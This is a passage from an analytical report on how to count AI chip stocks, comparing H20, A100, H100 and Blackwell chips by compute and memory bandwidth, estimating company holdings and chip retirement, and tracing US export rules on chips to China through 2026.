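| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ridge point (operations per byte) | 591 | 74 | 312 |
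| Users at the crossover | 295 | 37 | 156 |
| Weight by arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Weight by bandwidth | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.60 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s. They equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput and about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. The difference of nearly 1.6 million is more than half of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents for all the chips China can use. ChinaTalk counts H20s by arithmetic throughput but says the H20 is arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models.

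The A100 gains less from being counted by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic throughput. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 197,789 A100s, which equal about 62,000 H100s by arithmetic and 118,000 by bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is slightly too high, because A100s with 40 gigabytes have slower memory and a bandwidth weight of about 0.48.

An analyst who counts H20s by bandwidth should count every other chip the same way. This barely changes the B200's value, from about 2.3 to 2.4 H100-equivalents, but raises the H200's from 1.00 to 1.43. The Institute for Progress (IFP) attributes the H200's increase to its six stacks of newer memory, compared with the H100's five. A bandwidth count therefore has to separate H200s from H100s, which is difficult because Nvidia's accounts combine their sales. To total the bandwidth shipped each quarter, Epoch AI estimates the mix from a curve fitted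 around six public data points.

The bandwidth weight is only right while memory is the bottleneck. Ignoring the KV cache, the roofline formula gives these weights for decode:

| Users served at once | H20 | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 128 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 295 or more | 0.15 | 0.32 |

An H20 outperforms an H100 only up to about 44 users, and with 128 users even an A100 outperforms the H20. Long conversations make memory matter more relative to arithmetic. Speculative decoding, in which the system predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, has the opposite effect.

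Prompts also take time. If an H100 would spend a share f of its time on prefill and the rest on memory-limited decode, an H20 doing the same work has a weight of

1 ÷ (f ÷ 0.15 + (1 − f) ÷ 1.19).

When prefill takes up 20% of an H100's time, the H20's weight is 0.50, about the same as an A100's. At 50%, the H20's weight falls to 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the A100. The H20 matches the H100 only when prefill's share is below 3%. So 1.8 million is close to a ceiling for China's H20s, and few owners could reach it with H20s alone.

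Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe in *InferenceX v2* how leading laboratories run prefill (processing the prompt) and decode (writing the reply) on separate groups of chips. A company with both H800s and H20s could use the H800s for prefill and the H20s for decode, so that each chip does the work it does best. The value of an H20 therefore depends partly on which other chips its owner has.

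The case for unplugging old chips to save power is also weaker when they are used for decode. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The xPU-athalon* that Nvidia GPUs typically draw 45% to 60% of their rated power during memory-limited decode. For a 400-watt A100, that would be 180 to 240 watts, so a comparison based on rated power overstates how much power the owner would free up.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

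Inference performance depends on more than bandwidth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of FLOP/s. According to iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. It assumes each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. The score depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, the links between chips, and support for low-precision number formats.

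With so much cached text, memory size also becomes a limit. A model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B caches about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, so one such conversation takes up 43 gigabytes. Once the model's 70 gigabytes of weights are loaded, eight H100s or eight 80-gigabyte A100s have room for 13 conversations, eight H20s for 16, eight H200s for 24 and eight B300s for about 52. Eight 40-gigabyte A100s have room for only five. Many newer models compress the cache, so more conversations fit on the same chips.

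One GB300 equals eight H200s on the index, but about 2.5 by 8-bit arithmetic speed. Neither the A100 nor the H20 surpasses the H200 on any of the index's inputs, so each should score at most an eighth of a GB300. The H20 counts for much more when weighted by bandwidth, at half of a GB300.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. iXBT gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the first figure and dates the comparison from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Because both totals are cumulative, chips sold by mid-2025 made up 38% of the world's 8-bit computing power a year later (1 ÷ 2.6), but only 22% of its agentic inference capacity (1 ÷ 4.6).

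The Blackwell generation accounts for most of the difference. By mid-2026 it supplied about 73% of agentic capacity and 50% of peak computing power. Google's TPUv7 supplied 14% of agentic capacity, and all other chips, including every A100, H100, H200 and H20 in the data, supplied about 13%.

This discount measures how much of a particular job each chip can do, so it avoids the mistake of weighting chips by price. But it applies only to that job. A company that answers short questions would lose less by keeping its A100s than the index implies. If its customers switched to long agentic tasks, the same A100s would count for less.

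The index is also a modeled estimate that leaves out software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against the Chinese AI model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. If software reduces the H200's throughput by a smaller fraction, the true ratio is below eight. The growth rate may also be unusually high, because the move from Hopper to Blackwell was a large step. Epoch AI models Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, as having only about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300 per GPU.

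### Measured throughput

Tests can show an even larger gap between generations. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that measures chips at different speeds per user. Serving more users at once raises a chip's total output but slows the response to each user. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that a GB200 system delivered up to 55 times the throughput of H100s at 75 tokens per second per user. The ratio between the two in H100-equivalents (H100e) is 2.5.

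| Comparison | Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 to H200 | Peak 8-bit arithmetic | About 2.5 |
| GB300 to H200 | Memory bandwidth | About 1.7 |
| GB300 to H200 | Inference Performance Index | 8 |
| GB300 to H200 | AgentPerf, agents per megawatt | 24 |
| GB300 to H200 | AgentPerf, agents per GPU | 41 |
| GB200 to H100 | InferenceX, 75 tokens per second per user | Up to 55 |
| GB300 to H100 | InferenceX, both in FP8 | Up to 65 |
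| GB300 to H100 | InferenceX, FP4 against FP8 | Up to 100 |

AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, replays real coding sessions to find how many agents a system can run while meeting targets for output speed and waiting time. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200.

Speed targets explain part of the gap. Suppose eight chips share a 70-billion-weight model, so each holds 8.75 gigabytes of weights. An A100 that must produce 35 tokens per second for each user can read 57 gigabytes between tokens, which leaves 48 gigabytes for conversation data. An H100 can read its whole memory in that time, which leaves 71 gigabytes. The A100 can therefore serve 68% as many users. At 100 tokens per second it can serve 45% as many, and at 200 only 16%, because reading the weights takes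 up nearly all its time. An old chip can be quite useful for slow, long-running jobs but almost useless for a service that needs fast replies.

Connections between GPUs explain another part of the difference. The GB200 and the B200 have nearly the same arithmetic speed, but a GB200 system joins 72 GPUs with fast connections, while B200s come in groups of eight. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GB200 produced almost three times as much as each B200. At 130, the advantage nearly disappeared because the smaller batches fit within eight GPUs. The highest InferenceX ratios therefore apply only at particular speeds per user, and multiplying a whole fleet by 55 would be a serious mistake.

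Software can widen the gap after the chips are sold. B200 throughput doubled on some settings between October 2025 and February 2026 as engineers improved the code. The H200's result in a single-server test didn't change over the same period, which Patel and colleagues attribute to software that was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. So specifications predict a mature chip's performance fairly well on a simple workload, but less well when the work is spread over many chips.

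According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, InferenceX covers Nvidia chips from the H100 onward but not the H20, so its results cannot be used to confirm the bandwidth weights of 0.60 for the A100 and 1.19 for the H20. Golden and colleagues tested eight hardware platforms, including the A100, and found that the best choice varied with batch size, text length and model size. They also warn that judging prefill by arithmetic speed and decode by bandwidth ignores how many chips a model needs. For Llama 3.1 70B, that number ranged from 2 to 576 depending on the platform.

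### What H100e leaves out for training

Training processes large batches of text at once, so arithmetic speed usually matters more than memory bandwidth. H100e is therefore a better measure of a chip's capacity for training than for decode, but it still overrates some older chips for training.

Ignoring number formats causes one of the largest errors in counting older chips. Developers who train at 8 bits generally use FP8, which the A100 lacks. If an A100 has to train at 16 bits while an H100 uses FP8, the A100's weight relative to the H100 falls from 0.32 to 0.16 (312 ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s). Hopper chips lack FP4, so their weight falls in a similar way for work that suits that format. SemiAnalysis lists 15,000 dense FP4 TFLOP/s for each GB300, which is 7.6 times the H100's FP8 speed.

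Memory per chip sets the minimum cluster size for training a model. Training has to store the weights, a correction for each weight, and running averages of past corrections, which together take about 16 bytes per weight in a common recipe. A model with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights would therefore need 10.7 terabytes, or at least 135 chips with 80 gigabytes each or 269 A100s with 40 gigabytes each. Intermediate results take additional memory.

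The chips must also exchange their corrections at every step. A800s count the same as A100s in H100e, but their links are a third slower. If the exchange takes up a fifth of each step on A100s, and the chips cannot calculate during it, the step takes 10% longer on A800s. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second to the other seven GPUs in its server, but only 50 to the rest of the cluster.

Slower chips are needed in greater numbers, with more links between them, to do the same work. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s. If the failure rate per chip were the same, the H20 cluster would have nearly seven times as many interruptions, so its owner would lose more time to restarts as well as to communication.

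Training on a mix of chip generations can be slower than leaving the old chips out. In ordinary training, all chips finish a step before any of them starts the next. The fleet of 100,000 A100s, 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B200s adds up to 381,500 H100e, but if each chip gets an equal share of the work, all 300,000 run at the pace of an A100 and the cluster performs like 94,500 H100s. The B200s alone would perform like 250,000 H100s. The owner can recover much of the loss by giving faster chips more work, but this takes careful engineering, and an A100 with a small share of the arithmetic may still need a large share of the memory. Running separate jobs on each generation is often simpler.

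### The total stock and the largest usable cluster

An owner can spread inference across many data centers, as long as each has enough chips to hold the model, but a single large training run is much harder to divide. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, China's estimated 197,789 A100s could do that much work in about eight months if they formed one cluster. If the same chips were split among data centers of 10,000 and each trained alone, every data center would need nearly 13 years.

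Developers can link sites, but the corrections then have to cross long-distance connections, which are slower than those inside a building. Exchanging corrections less often reduces the traffic but may make training less effective. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, is easier to spread across sites because much of the work is generating text. Older and scattered chips can generate this text even if they are too slow or too far apart for the rest of training.

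A chip's usefulness also depends on access and repairs. More than half of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e consists of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or that smugglers brought into the country. ChinaTalk doubts that the rented chips can support large training runs, because of network delays. A reader's comment disputes this and suggests that rules against sending Chinese user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about delays if a run stays inside one overseas data center, where the chips exchange data mainly with each other, but delays become a problem when a run spans several sites. ChinaTalk's concern about the smuggled chips is maintenance, since Nvidia would not service them and it is unclear how well other engineers could.

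Even the largest sites hold a small part of the world's chips. In mid-2026, Epoch AI put the largest known AI data center, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, at roughly 700,000 H100e. That is about 3.5% of the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk cites as the world total.

The gap between two countries' largest clusters can also be wider than the gap between their total stocks. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. In November 2026, it estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by then the world's largest, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Horinger only as one of China's largest data centers, so the gap between the two countries'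 largest sites could be somewhat smaller.

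## Company stocks: chips owned, rented and retired while still working

SpaceX owns two large data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, but other companies use many of the chips in them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts at about 280,000 H100e. These chips belong in SpaceX's total when chips are counted by owner, but in Anthropic's when they are counted by user. The two counts can also differ for chips that their owners have switched off.

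### From Nvidia's revenue to one company's chips

Few companies publish how many accelerators they hold, so outsiders usually estimate the number from the seller's accounts. Epoch AI used a simple version of this method in 2024. It took Nvidia's data center revenue for the ten quarters to July 2024, $111 billion, and attributed 80% to 85% of it to chips. It assumed that Nvidia sold only A100s in 2022, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, and only H100s afterward, at $20,000 to $40,000. Dividing chip revenue by price gave roughly 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which Epoch AI then split among customers according to their share of Nvidia's sales.

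The current version divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a check on this division when he said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million of the older Hoppers and 2.5 million of the newer Blackwells, a total about 7% below Huang's when measured in H100e.

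Customer shares are less certain. Nvidia says that its four or five largest cloud and internet customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI therefore uses analysts' estimates, which imply shares of 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google through 2024. It then checks these shares against the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget during a rush to build AI data centers, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13%.

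Even one company's purchases in a single year can be hard to determine. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs, but the research firm Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000 that year. Meta never confirmed whether it bought as many as it had planned.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that the five companies known as the American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, and almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the five companies' share as about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The difference between two-thirds and 70% is small compared with the uncertainty about each company's purchases.

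These figures credit rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. They also count chips as owned once they are delivered, even though the first recipient may be a firm that assembles servers. Epoch AI warns against using the estimates to value a company's assets, because outside investors may own part of a data center that the explorer credits to a single company.

### Chips owned and chips used

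OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures what such companies have available by estimating how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Estimated use (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
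| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 30% of the 20 million that chip designers had sold by then. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most.

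For a company that rents chips, electricity use is often a better starting point than chip sales for estimating its stock. OpenAI has disclosed that its fleet drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier. The mix greatly affects the estimate because, with servers and networking included, a megawatt can power either about 340 H100e of A100s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s. A fleet of 1.9 gigawatts could therefore be anything from 650,000 H100e, if it held only A100s, to 2.3 million, if it held only GB200s.

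Another method divides spending on cloud computing by the rental price. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour. At that rate, Anthropic could have rented about 209,000 H100e for all 8,760 hours of a year. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. OpenAI's two results for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000.

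Anthropic's 2025 figure is less well supported. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had reason to understate its rival's capacity, but it probably did not do so by much, because Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. That share may be lower than three-quarters partly because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's.

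Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of this, or 3.4 million, was running, because new chips take weeks or months to install. Google has said that its cloud business takes around half of its machine-learning compute. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half, mostly to serve its Gemini models to businesses, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind would then have used 1.58 million H100e in total, less than a third of what Google owned.

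Google owned roughly 1.6 million H100e that it had not yet switched on, about as much as all the chips in Epoch AI's worldwide sales records for 2022 and 2023. When an owner's stock is growing this fast, chips not yet in use can distort its total far more than retired ones.

Some computing power is hard to assign to a single user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that may equal up to 25% of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI's power figures probably leave them out. Anthropic's total includes the chips on which Amazon and Google serve its models, because Anthropic pays for them. Nvidia sells chips and then rents some of them back to run its own cloud service.

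### What each method does with a retired chip

None of these methods was designed to track retirement, and they go wrong in different directions.

| Method | Starting point | What happens when an owner retires a working chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Seller's revenue, prices and customer shares | The first buyer keeps the credit for it |
| Data center records | Chips at known sites | It drops out if someone notices the change |
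| Power | Megawatts in use | It drops out if power use falls, but the estimate misses the gain if a newer chip takes over its power |
| Cloud spending | Bills and rental prices | It drops out when the customer stops paying |

The power method can therefore underestimate the compute of a company that replaces old chips with newer ones. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips stay in its fleet for several years because OpenAI rents them on long contracts. If OpenAI had instead swapped its entire 2023 fleet (0.2 gigawatts, or about 103,000 H100e) for GB200s using the same power, the estimate for the end of 2025 would be too low by about 140,000 H100e, or 8%. Even in this extreme case, the error is well inside the published range.

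A sales count never subtracts chips, so the first buyer's total can only rise. Epoch AI's ownership data, like its sales data, begin in 2022, so they leave out the seven- and eight-year-old TPUs that Google says it still runs. If Google's purchases of computing power had grown 2.5-fold a year, those TPUs would make up less than 0.2% of its total.

### When a working chip is worth unplugging

A company retires a working chip when it has a better use for whatever the chip takes up, usually power or space in a data center. Consider a site with 100 megawatts for servers and networking, before cooling. An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts, but its share of a complete server is 812.5 watts, and Epoch AI adds about 14% for networking and other equipment. The site can therefore run 100,000,000 ÷ (812.5 × 1.14), or about 108,000 A100s. The same calculation for later chips gives:

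| Chip | Power per chip with overheads (watts) | Chips in 100 MW | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 | 108,000 | 34,000 |
| H100 | 1,454 | 68,800 | 68,800 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | 2,090 | 47,900 | 121,000 |
| B300 in a GB300 system | 2,216 | 45,100 | 114,000 |

Replacing the A100s with B300s cuts the number of chips by more than half and multiplies the site's computing power by 3.4. The B300 does slightly worse than the B200 here because it draws more power for the same 8-bit speed. Its advantages are in memory and 4-bit arithmetic.

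Replacing the A100s with B300s removes 34,000 H100e and adds 114,000, so the owner gains 80,000. At $43,000 per chip, near the middle of Epoch AI's range of $38,000 to $49,000, the B300s would cost about $1.9 billion, or $24,000 for each H100e gained. In an empty building with its own power, the same chips would add the full 114,000 H100e at $17,000 each, so an owner with such a building would fill it first and leave the A100s running. Many owners have no such building, and a new one may take years to get a grid connection.

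Now suppose the company can buy only 10,000 B300s this year, each of which needs as much power as 2.4 A100s. If the site is full, the company must switch off about 23,900 A100s to make room, for a net gain of about 17,700 H100e. If it has 22 megawatts to spare somewhere, it keeps every A100 and gains 25,300 H100e. A company that can't get any new chips has no reason to switch off old ones to free up power, as long as their output covers their running costs.

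Rental prices give a rough estimate of how long it takes to recover the cost of replacing H100s with B300s. Epoch AI cites survey prices from August 2025 of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.96 for a B300 in a GB300 system. At those prices, a megawatt of H100s would earn about $7.8 million a year and a megawatt of B300s about $15.7 million. Electricity costs are about the same for both, so the swap would bring in an extra $7.8 million a year. The B300s would cost about $19.4 million, which the extra income would cover in two and a half years. Including the cost of the rest of the servers would make this longer.

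A shortage of computing power makes replacing H100s with B200s less attractive. In 2026 it lowered the ratio of B200 to H100 rents from about 2.5 to about 1.9. Assuming a B200 needs as much power as it does in a GB200 system, a megawatt of B200s earned 74% more than a megawatt of H100s in January but only 32% more in August. Some owners who would have replaced their H100s in January could reasonably have kept them in August.

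The swap also takes time, though for a site full of A100s this is a minor objection. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and needs about 140 kilowatts, as much as 21 or 22 A100 servers, so an older building may need new cooling and wiring first. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, once needed about three months to install new hardware but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. If the 100-megawatt site shut down for three months, the new chips' extra computing would make up the loss in less than six weeks.

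### How long companies keep their chips

The two best-known public statements about how long accelerators stay useful come from companies with a stake in the answer. The first is Amin Vahdat's claim, mentioned earlier, that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully utilized. The second is from Nvidia. According to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said on the company's November 19, 2025 earnings call that A100s it had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization, and she credited CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

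Epoch AI dates the first A100 shipments to June 2020, so the oldest were about five and a half years old when Kress spoke, slightly less than six.

Kress was also answering Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, who had recently attacked how large cloud companies depreciate their chips. If those companies write chips off too slowly, they overstate their profits, and Nvidia's biggest customers may want fewer next-generation chips. Google has a similar interest in long chip lives, since it probably owns more AI computing power than any other company and rents much of it out. Both statements are probably true, given the risk of misleading investors, but they cover only the chips still in service. If Google had kept only 500 of 10,000 chips and all 500 were busy, Vahdat's statement would still be true.

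Contracts are better evidence of what owners expect, because both sides have money at stake. Epoch AI notes that SemiAnalysis considers five-year contracts typical for AI computing. Meta's $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031, and its reported $10 billion deal with Google lasts six years. Customers would be unlikely to commit for five or six years if they expected the hardware to be useless after three. They could still be wrong, and none of these deals has ended yet.

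Customers bid up chip rents in 2026, which also gave owners little reason to scrap working chips. In May, Kress said that rents had risen 20% for the H100 and 15% for the A100 since the start of the year (Duprey, 2026, *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand Should Have Every AI*). Nvidia benefits from this claim too, but independent price indexes also rose.

Scarcity is harder to interpret, because A100s would become harder to find if demand rose or if cloud companies unplugged them to free up power. Trefis' *Why Is Nvidia's 6 Year Old GPU Still Sold Out?* (2026), an article for investors, describes A100s as virtually impossible to find in February and treats this as a sign of strong demand, which it probably is, since rents were rising. A notice that a cloud company will stop renting out a particular GPU is also ambiguous, because the company may scrap the chips, sell them or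 move them to internal work.

A company chooses its five- or six-year write-off schedule in advance, so the schedule is not evidence of how long a chip physically lasts. A chip can keep working for years after the schedule ends or fail long before then.

Large owners probably keep many accelerators in use for at least five years. The evidence on what share they keep that long is much weaker, and estimating a survival function requires that share.

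### Where retired chips go

A company can stop using chips itself while they remain in service, as SpaceX did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Most of the chips there are older Hopper GPUs. The deal earned SpaceX money but reduced the computing available for its own models by about 280,000 H100e. By mid-2026 SpaceX owned around 1.4 million H100e, of which its AI lab could use about 1.1 million or somewhat less.

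Other owners sell chips that still work. Suppose a large cloud company bought 10,000 A100s in 2022 and sells them to a smaller one in 2026. The seller's stock falls by 3,150 H100e, the buyer's rises by the same amount, and the world's stock does not change. If the seller had stored the chips instead, the world's stock would still include them, but they would sit unused. The world's stock shrinks only if someone scraps the chips or they fail.

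In this case, an estimate based on sales gets the world total right but the owners wrong, because it still assigns all 3,150 H100e to the first company. An estimate based on data center records can count the same chips twice. If observers find the buyer's new cluster but don't know that the seller emptied its old one, they count 6,300 H100e where only 3,150 exist. Epoch AI acknowledged this risk in its early-2025 estimate, which used such records, and argued that rapid growth kept the effect on the world total small.

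Growth does less to limit errors in estimates for a single company. If the owner of the three-generation example fleet, with its 381,500 H100e, sold all 100,000 A100s, it would have 350,000 H100e left, and an estimate based on Nvidia's sales would be 9% too high. The error could be much larger for the buyer. A small cloud company that built its whole business on those second-hand A100s would have 31,500 H100e in service, but the same method would put its stock at zero.

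## Why the A100 and H20 kept their value under export controls

An American cloud company that retires its A100s can replace them with B300s. A Chinese company cannot lawfully buy B300s, so it has more reason to keep its A100s running. A working chip is worth at most what it would cost to get the same work done another way. A ban on better chips therefore raises the value of chips already inside the border, and of any export-permitted chip that sellers may still ship there. As a formula,

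maximum value of old chip = (work of old chip ÷ work of substitute) × price of substitute − extra running costs.

Suppose a buyer can get B200s freely at $36,000 each. Enough B200 capacity to do the work of one A100 would cost about $4,540 (0.315 ÷ 2.5 × $36,000). The A100 would use about $1,860 more electricity for that work over four years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The A100 is therefore worth at most about $2,700 to that buyer.

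If the best chip on sale is the H200, the same A100 could be worth up to $19,400, seven times as much and well above the $12,000 it cost new. This estimate uses the price from a Chinese university tender in October 2026, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,600, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The formula assumes that the A100 will last as long as its substitute, so an A100 with half the remaining life would be worth roughly half as much.

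The ban supports the value of older chips in China only to the extent that it keeps Chinese companies from using newer ones. A company that can rent B300s in Malaysia at world prices will pay less for an old A100 at home.

### Export rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China, and presumed it would deny them. The rule covered a chip only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its total processing performance (TPP), as the measure is now called, was at least 4,800. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16) and links that carry 600 gigabytes per second, so it was just over the TPP limit and exactly at the link limit.

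Nvidia needed to get under only one limit, so it slowed only the links on the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the department dropped the link test, which brought both chips under the ban. It also added lower TPP limits for chips with high performance per unit of silicon area, one of them starting at 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
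|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not restricted | Not restricted |

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100, so in April 2025 the department began requiring a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government soon reversed itself. In July, Nvidia announced that it would get H20 licenses, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the H20 revenue.

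IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and another cut-down Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US would allow sales to China of the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the January 2026 rule that followed, under which the Commerce Department would review export applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers for domestic use. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory had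 to test the chips in the United States. The US also charged a 25% tariff on H200s that passed through the country on their way to China.

Few H200s reached mainland China in the following months. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reports that by February Nvidia had a license for a small number but no revenue from them. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through American territory. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

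Washington approved far more chips for sale to China than Beijing allowed in. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* cites congressional data showing that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* said that by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

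The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, or only $4,000 per chip if those sales covered all 600,000. Nvidia may have recorded other sales in earlier quarters, intermediaries may own some of the chips, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department introduced a rule on rented chips. Chinese companies had been using data centers in Southeast Asia because earlier rules restricted the sale of chips but did not clearly restrict the sale of computing time on them, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains. BIS (2026), the department's export control agency, presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim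 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company no longer shipped licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The cause may not be political, because Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* quotes her as telling CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere. The company may be phasing out a product two generations old. Jensen Huang, the most prominent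 advocate of selling to China, returned as chief executive within a week, so the policy could change again. In late November 2026, American law still allowed H200 exports under license, but Nvidia had stopped shipping them and Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale.

### What Chinese buyers paid

The H20 sold well until Beijing turned against it. SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell about one million that year for more than $12 billion, or roughly $12,000 each. Each chip provides 0.15 H100e of arithmetic, so buyers were paying about $80,000 per H100e when an H100 cost around $30,000. Measured by memory bandwidth, they were paying about $10,000 per H100e, a third of the H100's price. Scarcity explains part of the demand, but a company that mainly generated text could have had good reason to buy H20s even without a ban.

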